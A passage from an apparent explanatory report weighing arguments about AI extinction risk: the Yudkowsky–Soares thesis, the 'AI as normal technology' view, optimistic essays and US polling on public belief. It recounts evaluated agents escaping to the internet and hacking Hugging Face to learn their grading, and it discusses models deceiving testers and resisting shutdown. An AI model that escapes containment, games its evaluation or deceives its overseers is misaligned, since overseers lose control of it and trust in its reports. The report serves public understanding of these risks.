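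Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is harder to check because it is conditional and gives no date. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The book lists dangers that people ignored, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl, and the review counters with predicted disasters that never happened, such as Malthus's population crisis and the Y2K computer bug. The review also concedes that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. The nanotechnology forecast is a reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, but neither list can establish whether the danger from AI is real.

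### From possible to almost certain

Most of this evidence supports the claim that AI *could* cause a catastrophe, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say that superintelligence built with anything like current methods *would*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three premises that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for at length: that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this is doomed. The reviewer thinks they also rely on two equally important premises that they barely argue for.

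To be 95% sure that even three premises are all true, a person has to give each one a probability of about 98%, assuming the ones before it are true. At 90% each, the combined probability is 73%, and at 70% each it is 34%. According to a review published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the book does not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anybody builds a superhuman system.

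Yudkowsky and Soares reply that extinction doesn't depend on an unlikely series of misfortunes. They argue that very few of the goals a system might end up with leave room for people, so nearly every path ends in extinction, just as an ice cube in hot water melts however its molecules move. The argument is strong if training picks goals more or less blindly, but much weaker if learning from human writing and human approval moves systems towards human aims, even imperfectly. The misbehaviour of 2025 and 2026 shows that this influence is unreliable, but doesn't rule it out.

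Soares's forecast is less extreme than the book's title. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k)...* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares sees a better than even chance that humanity doesn't have ten years left. The two claims are compatible because his forecast allows for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in that time.

A speaker can make the case for caution without claiming near certainty. Scher and colleagues argue for an international halt because success at alignment is "far from guaranteed", and say that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* calls a 5% chance a cause for extreme alarm. In *Book Review*, an essay on Alexander's blog, the reviewer recalls asking MIRI why it deserved funding more than newer groups with better connections. MIRI's answer was "moral clarity", whereas the reviewer and most others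 in AI safety were uncertain and confused. A clear message is easier to remember, but a speaker who sounds more certain than the evidence allows lets critics refute the certainty and ignore the risk.

### A newcomer's assessment

The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to worry much more about climate change than about AI. He began to study the subject after agreeing to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, founded by Jacob Tsimerman, who wrote the taxonomy of omnicide with Critch. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) admits he had put off thinking about the risk partly because he feared that doing so would give him moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. When another mathematician handed him Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he finished it within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected from the reviews.

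Gowers describes the debate as a series of layers. The bottom layer contains the arguments that occur to everyone at first, the next contains the standard replies, and so on. He places his own earlier arguments in the bottom layer. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, in which his main point was that an AI system would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. The recording never appeared, and Gowers suspects that Yudkowsky was not interested in such basic arguments. He hopes people who dismiss the risk for such reasons will realise that there are replies to their arguments, and that they need to answer those replies. He does not say how large the risk is, because he is "far too uncertain" to argue for a particular position.

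His change of mind is modest evidence that the argument holds up when a capable and reluctant reader examines it. The test wasn't neutral, because he had already joined the institute's panel and the person who gave him the book had moved into AI safety herself. He finds it disheartening when climate deniers repeat points that other people answered long ago, and he sees his own old arguments about AI similarly. That comparison needs care, because replies to climate deniers can draw on decades of measurements, while many replies to AI sceptics are further arguments about systems that nobody has built. A sceptic who learns that a standard reply exists therefore still has to check whether it is a good one.

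## Explaining why a benign outcome might be expected

People who argue against forecasts of doom hold different views of the future. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who oppose using p(doom) in policy, expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, expect it to change almost everything within years and think people can keep it safe. Other critics make no forecast and argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does. Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky's forecast of doom, but his picture of the next ten years is closer to Yudkowsky's than to Narayanan's, because he and Yudkowsky both expect machines far more capable than people.

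### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is "normal" in the sense that it is a tool people can keep control of and its effects will arrive at the pace of earlier tools. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean minor.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from laboratory to economy into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt them, and organisations and laws eventually change to get the full value from them. Each stage can only move so fast, so a sudden advance in AI's abilities need not change the world just as suddenly. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because factory owners gained little until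 they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes do serious damage. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not let them learn by crashing.

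Narayanan and Kapoor think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, not intelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but their tools and knowledge give them far more power. AI is another such tool, so the fair comparison is between AI acting alone and people working with AI, and in most fields they expect AI alone to have little advantage. Writers on superintelligence usually assume that a very capable system will gain power, and ask how to make it use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent it from gaining power by giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs.

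Their policy is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb a shock and recover. A model has no way to distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so email filters and secure browsers protect people better than training the model to refuse. Most of their proposals would help even if their view of AI is wrong, but they admit that some would not. Releasing models openly, for example, gives defenders better tools and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to contain.

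None of this implies a low p(doom) by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the "median outcome" and have not tried to assign probabilities. A person could accept their whole account of the most likely future and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, since the median doesn't depend on how bad the worst tenth of cases are. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show it. They group it with the asteroid YR4 rather than with nuclear war. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more observations settled whether it was on course. Research is much less likely to settle whether there will be a nuclear war. This distinction is a good argument for funding research on misalignment. But the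 asteroid deserved attention until astronomers ruled out an impact, and companies may build dangerous AI systems before anyone finishes the research.

Slow, ordinary change could still be bad. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) groups together people who expect AI to take over much human work without overturning civilisation, and finds that their views range from highly optimistic to pessimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn of inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, and recall the harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution. If they are right, humanity stays in control, but whether people end up worse off depends on politics.

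### How the argument has held up

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor separated their economic case from their safety case and said a reader could accept either without the other. The economic case is that better models won't remove the obstacles to adoption. The safety case is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, which they think "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They acknowledged that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement.

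In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) repeated the condition, defending the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He is not very worried about that possibility, because even a system that built its own successor would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years, and no amount of intelligence will make it possible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead.

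The economic case has held up so far. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about safety, accepted it in 2026 because American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Narayanan's team also found that the accuracy of AI agents rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability, which includes doing the same task correctly every time, rose by only five or ten percentage points. That would explain why companies hesitate to let agents work alone.

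Claims about what AI can do have held up less well. The 2025 essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. By summer 2026 the best bots had matched a team of professionals, who had been far ahead a year earlier. This doesn't refute the prediction, but the trend is against it. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in the 2025 guide that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. METR now attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, which is at least the beginning of the feedback loop.

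In Seoul, Narayanan also said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great moments of human scientific creativity. Four months later, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites this proof among other evidence of fast progress, including that the length of software tasks AI can manage has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Narayanan could fairly answer that proofs are easy to check, that he expected AI to do best on checkable work, and that a person and an AI found this proof together, but his remark about creativity still looks much too confident.

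The incidents of summer 2026 further challenge the safety case. The guide says that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". But *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts how hundreds of OpenAI agents under evaluation reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Slow adoption offered no protection, because no customer had adopted these agents. Kapoor and Narayanan present their view of such incidents as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. The episode can be read as supporting that view, since tighter limits on access might well have prevented it, but it weakens their expectation that organisations will apply such limits as a matter of course.

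Their reply to Thompson, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, had already conceded a related point, that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational change. They had criminals and terrorists in mind, but the point applies equally to an escaped AI system. They answer that restricting models would gain only a few months before rivals caught up, so governments should use that time to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other weak targets.

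Opponents dispute the reasoning as well as the predictions. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six theses, including that AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. Williams, who leans towards scepticism, thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that change will be slower and smaller than the AI companies expect, not that it will go in another direction. That seems right. Slower change would give people more time to respond, but this would help only if they used it.

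### Promising the best and warning of the worst

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, describes what might follow if companies build "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and everything goes well. He suggests that such AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. It might prevent or cure most diseases, perhaps double the human lifespan, and reduce poverty and mental illness. He accepts that experiments and trials take time, but argues that drug trials are slow largely because the drugs being tested barely work, and that better drugs would show their effects sooner. He and Narayanan agree that experiments and trials limit progress, but disagree about how much AI could speed them up. The expert panel described earlier forecast an American life expectancy of 95 in 2100 under rapid progress, which is much closer to Narayanan's view.

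Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, has a calmer tone, though he writes that "the takeoff has started". He reassures readers that people adapt. They are amazed by each new ability, then take it for granted, and he expects them to still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. He also expected 2026 to bring systems that could work out novel insights, and that year they did so in mathematics.

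Neither essay gives much reason to think that things *will* go well. Amodei set out to describe what success would look like. Altman's plan is to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, but more than a year later his chief scientist warned that alignment was still unsolved. Getting used to a technology isn't evidence that it is safe either. People used leaded petrol for decades while it damaged their health.

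Part of Amodei's good future also depends on who develops powerful AI first. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage in which democracies turn their lead in AI into a lasting advantage, an "eternal 1991". Many people in China may not consider that outcome benign.

Promising cures and warning of extinction are consistent, though the combination can sound dishonest, because both claims follow from the premise that AI will be extremely powerful. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave his "non-zero chance" warning in a lecture at Oxford, and published an essay based on it together with a short story about a positive singularity (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). A system that can design a cure for most cancers can probably design a pathogen, so the more capable people expect AI to be,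 the more seriously they should take both extremes. Amodei's 75% and 25% fit this pattern.

The combination is also convenient, because the benefits justify building the technology and the danger justifies leaving it to a careful company. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. A convenient belief can still be true, so a listener does better to check whether the speaker attaches the same conditions to the benefits as to the danger. Someone who says AI "will" cure cancer but "could" cause a catastrophe is forecasting the cure, although it too is only a possibility.

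### Four arguments for a general audience

Yann LeCun's best-known argument is that AI has no wants. In a 2019 essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people seek dominance because evolution shaped them as social animals competing to survive. Machines did not evolve that way, so intelligence alone gives them no urge to rule or to stay alive. This is a good answer to films in which a computer becomes conscious and resents its makers. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the word "rogue", calling it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues.

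The standard reply comes from Stuart Russell, who points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, whether or not the machine has feelings. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did so to score well on a test, which didn't require wanting power. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer (2026) sensibly argues that the systems have not rebelled but still pose risks.

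LeCun also argues that designers would be foolish to give a powerful machine an objective without building in safeguards, and he favours systems whose guardrails are part of the design. But developers can't install goals by hand in today's language models, which LeCun himself regards as a dead end and wants to replace with a different design. If he's right about the replacement, his argument could apply to future systems, but it is little reassurance about the language models that companies are now racing to improve.

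A second popular argument is that people find faults and correct them. LeCun compares demands to make superintelligence safe now with asking engineers to make jet engines safe before anyone had built one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible. They argue that if it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anybody put it in charge of a factory. They also point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, with a reputation for caution, outlasted Cruise and Uber's more careless self-driving unit.

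Correcting AI systems after they fail works when people can see the failures and survive them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a failure that internal tests missed. The company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis detection tool that had looked accurate in those tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases, partly because it had learned to rely on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. People discovered the fault only after hospitals were using the tool. This objection is stronger if a system behaves well *because* someone is testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and note that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to catch it. That hope is reasonable, but developers would have to succeed before a deceptive system gained enough power to make correction impossible.

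People also argue that power takes more than intelligence. A brilliant machine can't do much without money, laboratories or legal authority, and institutions control access to all of them. Pinker makes a version of this point, which is a strong objection to stories in which a computer conquers the world within days. The best reply is that people may hand over the power themselves because it saves them time and money. Narayanan says that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be "already dystopian", whether or not the AI was aligned, and he wants governments to prevent it. That is a reason to fight for limits on AI, which he admits will be hard, but it isn't evidence that the limits will hold.

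Finally, earlier predictions of doom failed, and so have some less dramatic forecasts about AI. Hinton said about a decade ago that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, and there are now more of them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, cites the legal scholar Matthew Tokson's point that people have a very poor record of predicting how technologies will develop. This should lower anyone's confidence in detailed stories of either catastrophe or success.

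The failure of every past extinction prediction is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone alive to check would find the same record whether the danger had been large or small. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, has a more informative record. In 2021 he described how AI might develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded. A claim that AI will kill everyone depends on both kinds of prediction being right.

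### Putting present harms first

The distraction argument is older than the present wave of warnings. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause on giant AI experiments, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of language models replied that the harms of AI were already here and came from the companies that deployed it. The harms they cited included exploited workers, biased systems and synthetic media.

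Their successors give several reasons for putting such harms first. Biased decisions, lost jobs and surveillance already have identifiable victims, and governments have tools for dealing with them, such as liability and audits. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) argues that talk of rogue synthetic minds misdirects public concern and derails policy, and that utopian hype does the same. Saying that an AI "escaped" can also shift blame, because people may forget to ask who ran the experiment.

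In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport flatly denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence. He blames the Hugging Face attack on the recklessness of OpenAI, which removed restrictions from its agents and released them into "poorly fenced digital wilds" to do well on a hacking test. He expects more "cyber mayhem" rather than a catastrophe, and wants outsiders to intervene. His evidence of negligence is much stronger than his support for the claim that these companies can't build superintelligence. He says we are many key innovations away from it, but he doesn't identify them, and AI has since made progress that many sceptics thought would require such innovations.

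Some critics who say that talk of extinction is a distraction also reject the idea that AI is "normal", as Watters (2026) does in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. Suspicions about the companies' motives do not settle how dangerous the technology is. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that executives support a slowdown for selfish reasons, but still warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

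The best reply to the distraction argument is that the odds do matter, despite its phrase "whatever the odds". If the chance of extinction within ten years were 10%, few people would call concern about it a distraction from biased hiring software. The argument persuades only people who already think the odds are very low or that nothing useful can be done about them, and it supports neither belief. It also assumes that concern for one danger reduces concern for another, which researchers have tested in experiments covered in the next section. Some measures, such as protection for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports, would help against a negligent company whether the result was a data breach or something far worse.

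### Which arguments change the odds

Carlsmith's premises give a way to sort these arguments, since an argument can lower his estimate only by lowering at least one of them.

| Argument | What it would lower, if sound |
|---|---|
| AI spreads slowly | The chance that systems in use do enormous damage by a given date |
| AI has no drive of its own | The chance that systems seek power in ways nobody intended |
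| People find and correct faults | The chance that dangerous systems come into use and do enormous damage |
| Power takes more than intelligence | The chance that the damage grows until humanity is disempowered |
| Earlier predictions of doom failed | No particular premise, but confidence in anyone's forecast |
| Extinction talk is a distraction | Nothing; it changes what to work on first |

Someone who found LeCun's argument and the argument about power convincing might halve the probabilities Carlsmith gives his third and fifth premises, from 40% to 20% each. His original estimate would then fall from 5.1% to about 1.3%. Slow adoption may only delay the danger, so it could greatly lower a forecast for 2035 while barely changing one for 2100.

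The optimistic essays don't belong in the table because they describe what people could gain if they avoid catastrophe. A later section discusses the separate decision of how much risk or delay those gains would justify.

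## Measuring what the public believes and how wording changes it

In polls from October 2025 to September 2026, the share of Americans who expected or feared an AI catastrophe, or a loss of control, ranged from 27% to 84%. Most of that gap is probably due to differences in what the polls asked people to judge and which answers they offered, rather than to changes in public opinion during the year.

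### Who paid, and what they asked

News organisations commissioned several of these polls. Yahoo News used the polling company YouGov, and *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) gives the results. Politico used Public First, a London firm, and the Turkish news agency Anadolu reported the findings in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The magazine The Argument ran its own poll, which Jain (2026) presented in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Alarming results attract readers, and The Argument reserves its full breakdowns for paying subscribers, but none of the three outlets has an obvious stake in how governments regulate AI.

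Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mainly brings publicity to a university. The AI Policy Institute has more at stake. It describes its polling as independent, but it publishes for legislators who are deciding how to regulate AI, and it titled its 2026 publication *The AI Safety Majority*, which is itself a political argument.

| Poll | Date and US sample | What respondents said | Share |
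|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025, 1,770 adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Yahoo News/YouGov | Same poll | AI is somewhat or very likely to advance beyond human control | 63% |
| Politico/Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
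| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, adults | They are very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| AI Policy Institute | 10 to 11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | The risk of losing control is serious and Congress should ensure someone addresses it | 84% |

The 84% comes from a statement that combines two claims, so a voter who wants Congress to look into AI but thinks the danger is small can't agree with one and reject the other. Respondents could only agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Quinnipiac's question also sets a low bar, because a system that "could potentially" threaten survival may be very unlikely to do so.

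Answers to policy questions are just as sensitive to wording. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% did. Campaigners for and against a ban could each truthfully cite the figure that suits them, though both come from the same survey of the same people. The institute reports both figures and concludes that voters were rejecting the absence of rules more than asking for a ban.

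The September polls differ for a similar reason. Politico asked respondents to choose between saying that AI is good enough and developers should pause (48%) and saying that development should continue (31%). Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. It also found that most worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though they are optimistic about scientific advances.

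In a YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. When Quinnipiac asked Americans a similar question, about as many were concerned (73%), but more were very concerned (38%).

### "Likely", "concerned" and "5%"

A woman who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity this century might call that outcome "not very likely" but say she is "very" concerned about it, because a one-in-twenty chance of everyone dying is dreadful. Politico would probably record her as seeing a moderate risk. The same belief would count as calm in the Yahoo poll and as alarmed in the other two.

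Questions about concern are ambiguous because they don't separate how bad an outcome would be from how probable it is. Some people rate how bad extinction would be, and others rate how worried they actually are. "Concerned" is also a fairly mild word. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 US adults choose from a list of feelings about advances in AI, 47% picked "concerned" and 23% picked "scared".

People don't use the word "likely" as a forecaster would, so questions about likelihood are less precise than they seem. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans how likely each of several threats was to wipe out humanity. 70% said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to do so, 67% said the same of a world war, 62% of an act of God, 44% of AI, 36% of a global inability to have children and 25% of an alien invasion. Those shares add up to 304%, so the average respondent rated about three of the six threats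 at least somewhat likely. Because humanity can end only once, no two of these threats can each have a better than even chance of ending it, unless they overlap, as nuclear weapons and world war do. "Somewhat likely" must therefore often have meant a probability well below 50%, and perhaps only that the respondent could imagine it happening.

Asking for a percentage avoids that problem, though the public's answers about tiny risks still depend heavily on how the question is asked. Percentages can also reverse the impression that the public is unusually frightened. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, members of the public thought a major AI disaster was much less likely than the experts did.

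None of the questions in the table sets a deadline, so "likely" could mean by 2030 or within 300 years.

### Whether the September warnings changed opinion

SmarterArticles compares Politico's 63% after the September 2026 warnings with the 53% from October 2025 and concludes that belief "rose on cue". But one poll asked about the size of a risk and the other about likelihood, so the ten-point gap could appear even if nobody had changed their mind. The same kind of comparison can make it look as if people calmed down. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found 64%, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

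Pollsters can show a change in opinion only by repeating a question, and repeated questions give a less dramatic picture. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of 1,277 adults said in September that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the series began in March. But if the August sample was about as large, this three-point rise could be due to chance, which would become an unlikely explanation only at a difference of roughly four points.

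Quinnipiac found no rise on its own repeated question. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with the 55% that Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March. However, people could become more afraid of extinction without expecting more harm in their daily lives, so this question could easily miss the change that the warnings were most likely to cause.

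YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) draws on a poll from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings. Judging by these reports and the Reuters figures, general concern probably rose somewhat. None of these comparisons uses the same question about extinction from shortly before and shortly after the warnings, so they can't show how far that belief moved.

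Polling over a longer period gives reason to doubt that any rise in concern will last. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, soon after GPT-4 appeared, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). That share fell to 43% in November (YouGov, 2023) and to 36% by the end of 2024, as MarketingProfs reported, then rose again between March and June 2025, according to YouGov. Broader unease about AI has hardly changed since 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, the same share as in 2023, after a jump from 38% in 2022.

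An overall figure can also hide a change in one group. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Human extinction from AI is becoming a partisan subject in the United States, and President Trump's description of such fears as a hoax may speed that up. Communicators can still find common ground on specific safeguards. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The gap was wider in YouGov's September poll, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

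### Why agreement may not change behaviour or votes

Jain's poll is the best evidence on how belief relates to political priorities, because the same voters answered questions about both. While 27% thought extinction likely, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, only about 2% did both. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who named AI must therefore have had some other reason, perhaps jobs or data centres.

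Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which goes too far. Someone may care a great deal and still find two other problems more pressing. Fox News (2026) found in March that 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, but 86% were that concerned about inflation and 81% about healthcare.

People also expect AI to affect others more than themselves. In YouGov's spring survey, 61% thought it would affect society a lot, while 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. The survey also found that 46% expected a negative effect on society and 28% a negative effect on themselves. Taken literally, those answers are hard to reconcile with a belief in extinction, which would affect everyone. Many people who say that AI will probably destroy humanity may therefore not have connected this with their own future.

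SmarterArticles points out that people who read the September warnings went straight back to using chatbots, and that only about 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 that it calls the largest AI safety protest up to then. The small turnout is fair evidence that few people feel strongly enough to act. Continued chatbot use is weaker evidence, because one person giving chatbots up would not noticeably change the chance of catastrophe. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48% of people who use AI every day are worried about it, compared with half of all Americans.

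In a March survey, Gallup asked people to rate 16 national worries that it had chosen. AI wasn't on the list, so respondents couldn't rate it, and its absence doesn't support SmarterArticles' further argument that AI can't matter much to people.

A speaker who quotes a majority as proof that the public demands action should look for a second question that makes people weigh that action against a drawback. Quinnipiac asked about safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% still supported them. Because the question names a drawback, the answers are better evidence of what people would accept than a bare expression of concern, although slower development would have no noticeable downside for most respondents.

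### Whether warnings crowd out present harms

Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction are making a partly psychological claim, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from picking the analysis that gives the result they want. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

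The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which already worried them much more. With so many participants, even a fairly small drop would probably have shown up. Someone who warns an audience about loss of control therefore has little reason to fear that the audience will stop caring about biased software.

The experiments can't show whether the same is true of institutions. A person can hold two worries at once, but a legislature has limited sitting days and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, makes this distinction and says the question remains open for agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

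When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents harming humanity on their own. Loss of control is therefore the lesser worry for most listeners, and a speaker on the subject may need to explain why it deserves separate attention.

Some critics blame fear of AI on human-like language, such as the word "rogue" discussed in the last section. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this claim on 815 Americans recruited online. Most of them read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions used human terms such as "think", and others replaced them with terms such as "mechanisms". Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, including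 how much they agreed that people might one day be unable to turn off advanced AI.

The warnings shifted people's views substantially, while human-like wording had either no immediate effect or a small one. This suggests that a message's content matters more than human-like wording, at least over a single sitting. Hou and colleagues caution that years of exposure to such wording could have a larger effect. The people who read the warnings also knew their opinions were being studied, and may partly have given the answers they thought were expected. Accuracy is still a good reason to avoid saying that a system "wants" to escape, but the experiment gives little support to critics who blame such words for frightening people.

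### The Harvard event

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the survey answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. They answered the question about extinction or similar disempowerment from the 2023 researcher survey, and were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference.

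The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their answer, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The average is a better measure of the talk's effect than the median, which rose from 50% to 70% partly because of the answer sheet's format. People ticked ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range, so a few people ticking the next box could move the median by 20 points.

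| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, as one would expect, since the others had already heard the arguments. The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be due to chance. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so hearing the talk may have changed how some listeners judged their earlier knowledge.

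These are the clearest effect sizes available for a live argument, but they probably overstate the effect the argument would have elsewhere. The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its average estimate beforehand was already about three times that of the AI researchers. Soares had an interest in the result as both speaker and co-author. No comparison group heard a different talk, listeners may have felt some pressure to agree even in an anonymous poll, and nobody polled them again a month later.

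Agreement depended far more on who was asked than on whether they had heard the talk. Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, and agreement rose from 93% before the talk to 96% after. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the same sentence, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Some of the gap between these groups may reflect the different dates, but communicators will learn very little about everyone else from the reactions of people who came to hear them.

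The talk also raised people's average confidence from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase, 0.8 points, among newcomers. The hour of discussion gave the audience no new way to check a forecast about superintelligence, so a speaker who wants to inform an audience and not just persuade it should spend some of that hour on how uncertain the estimates are.

### Percentages, odds and words

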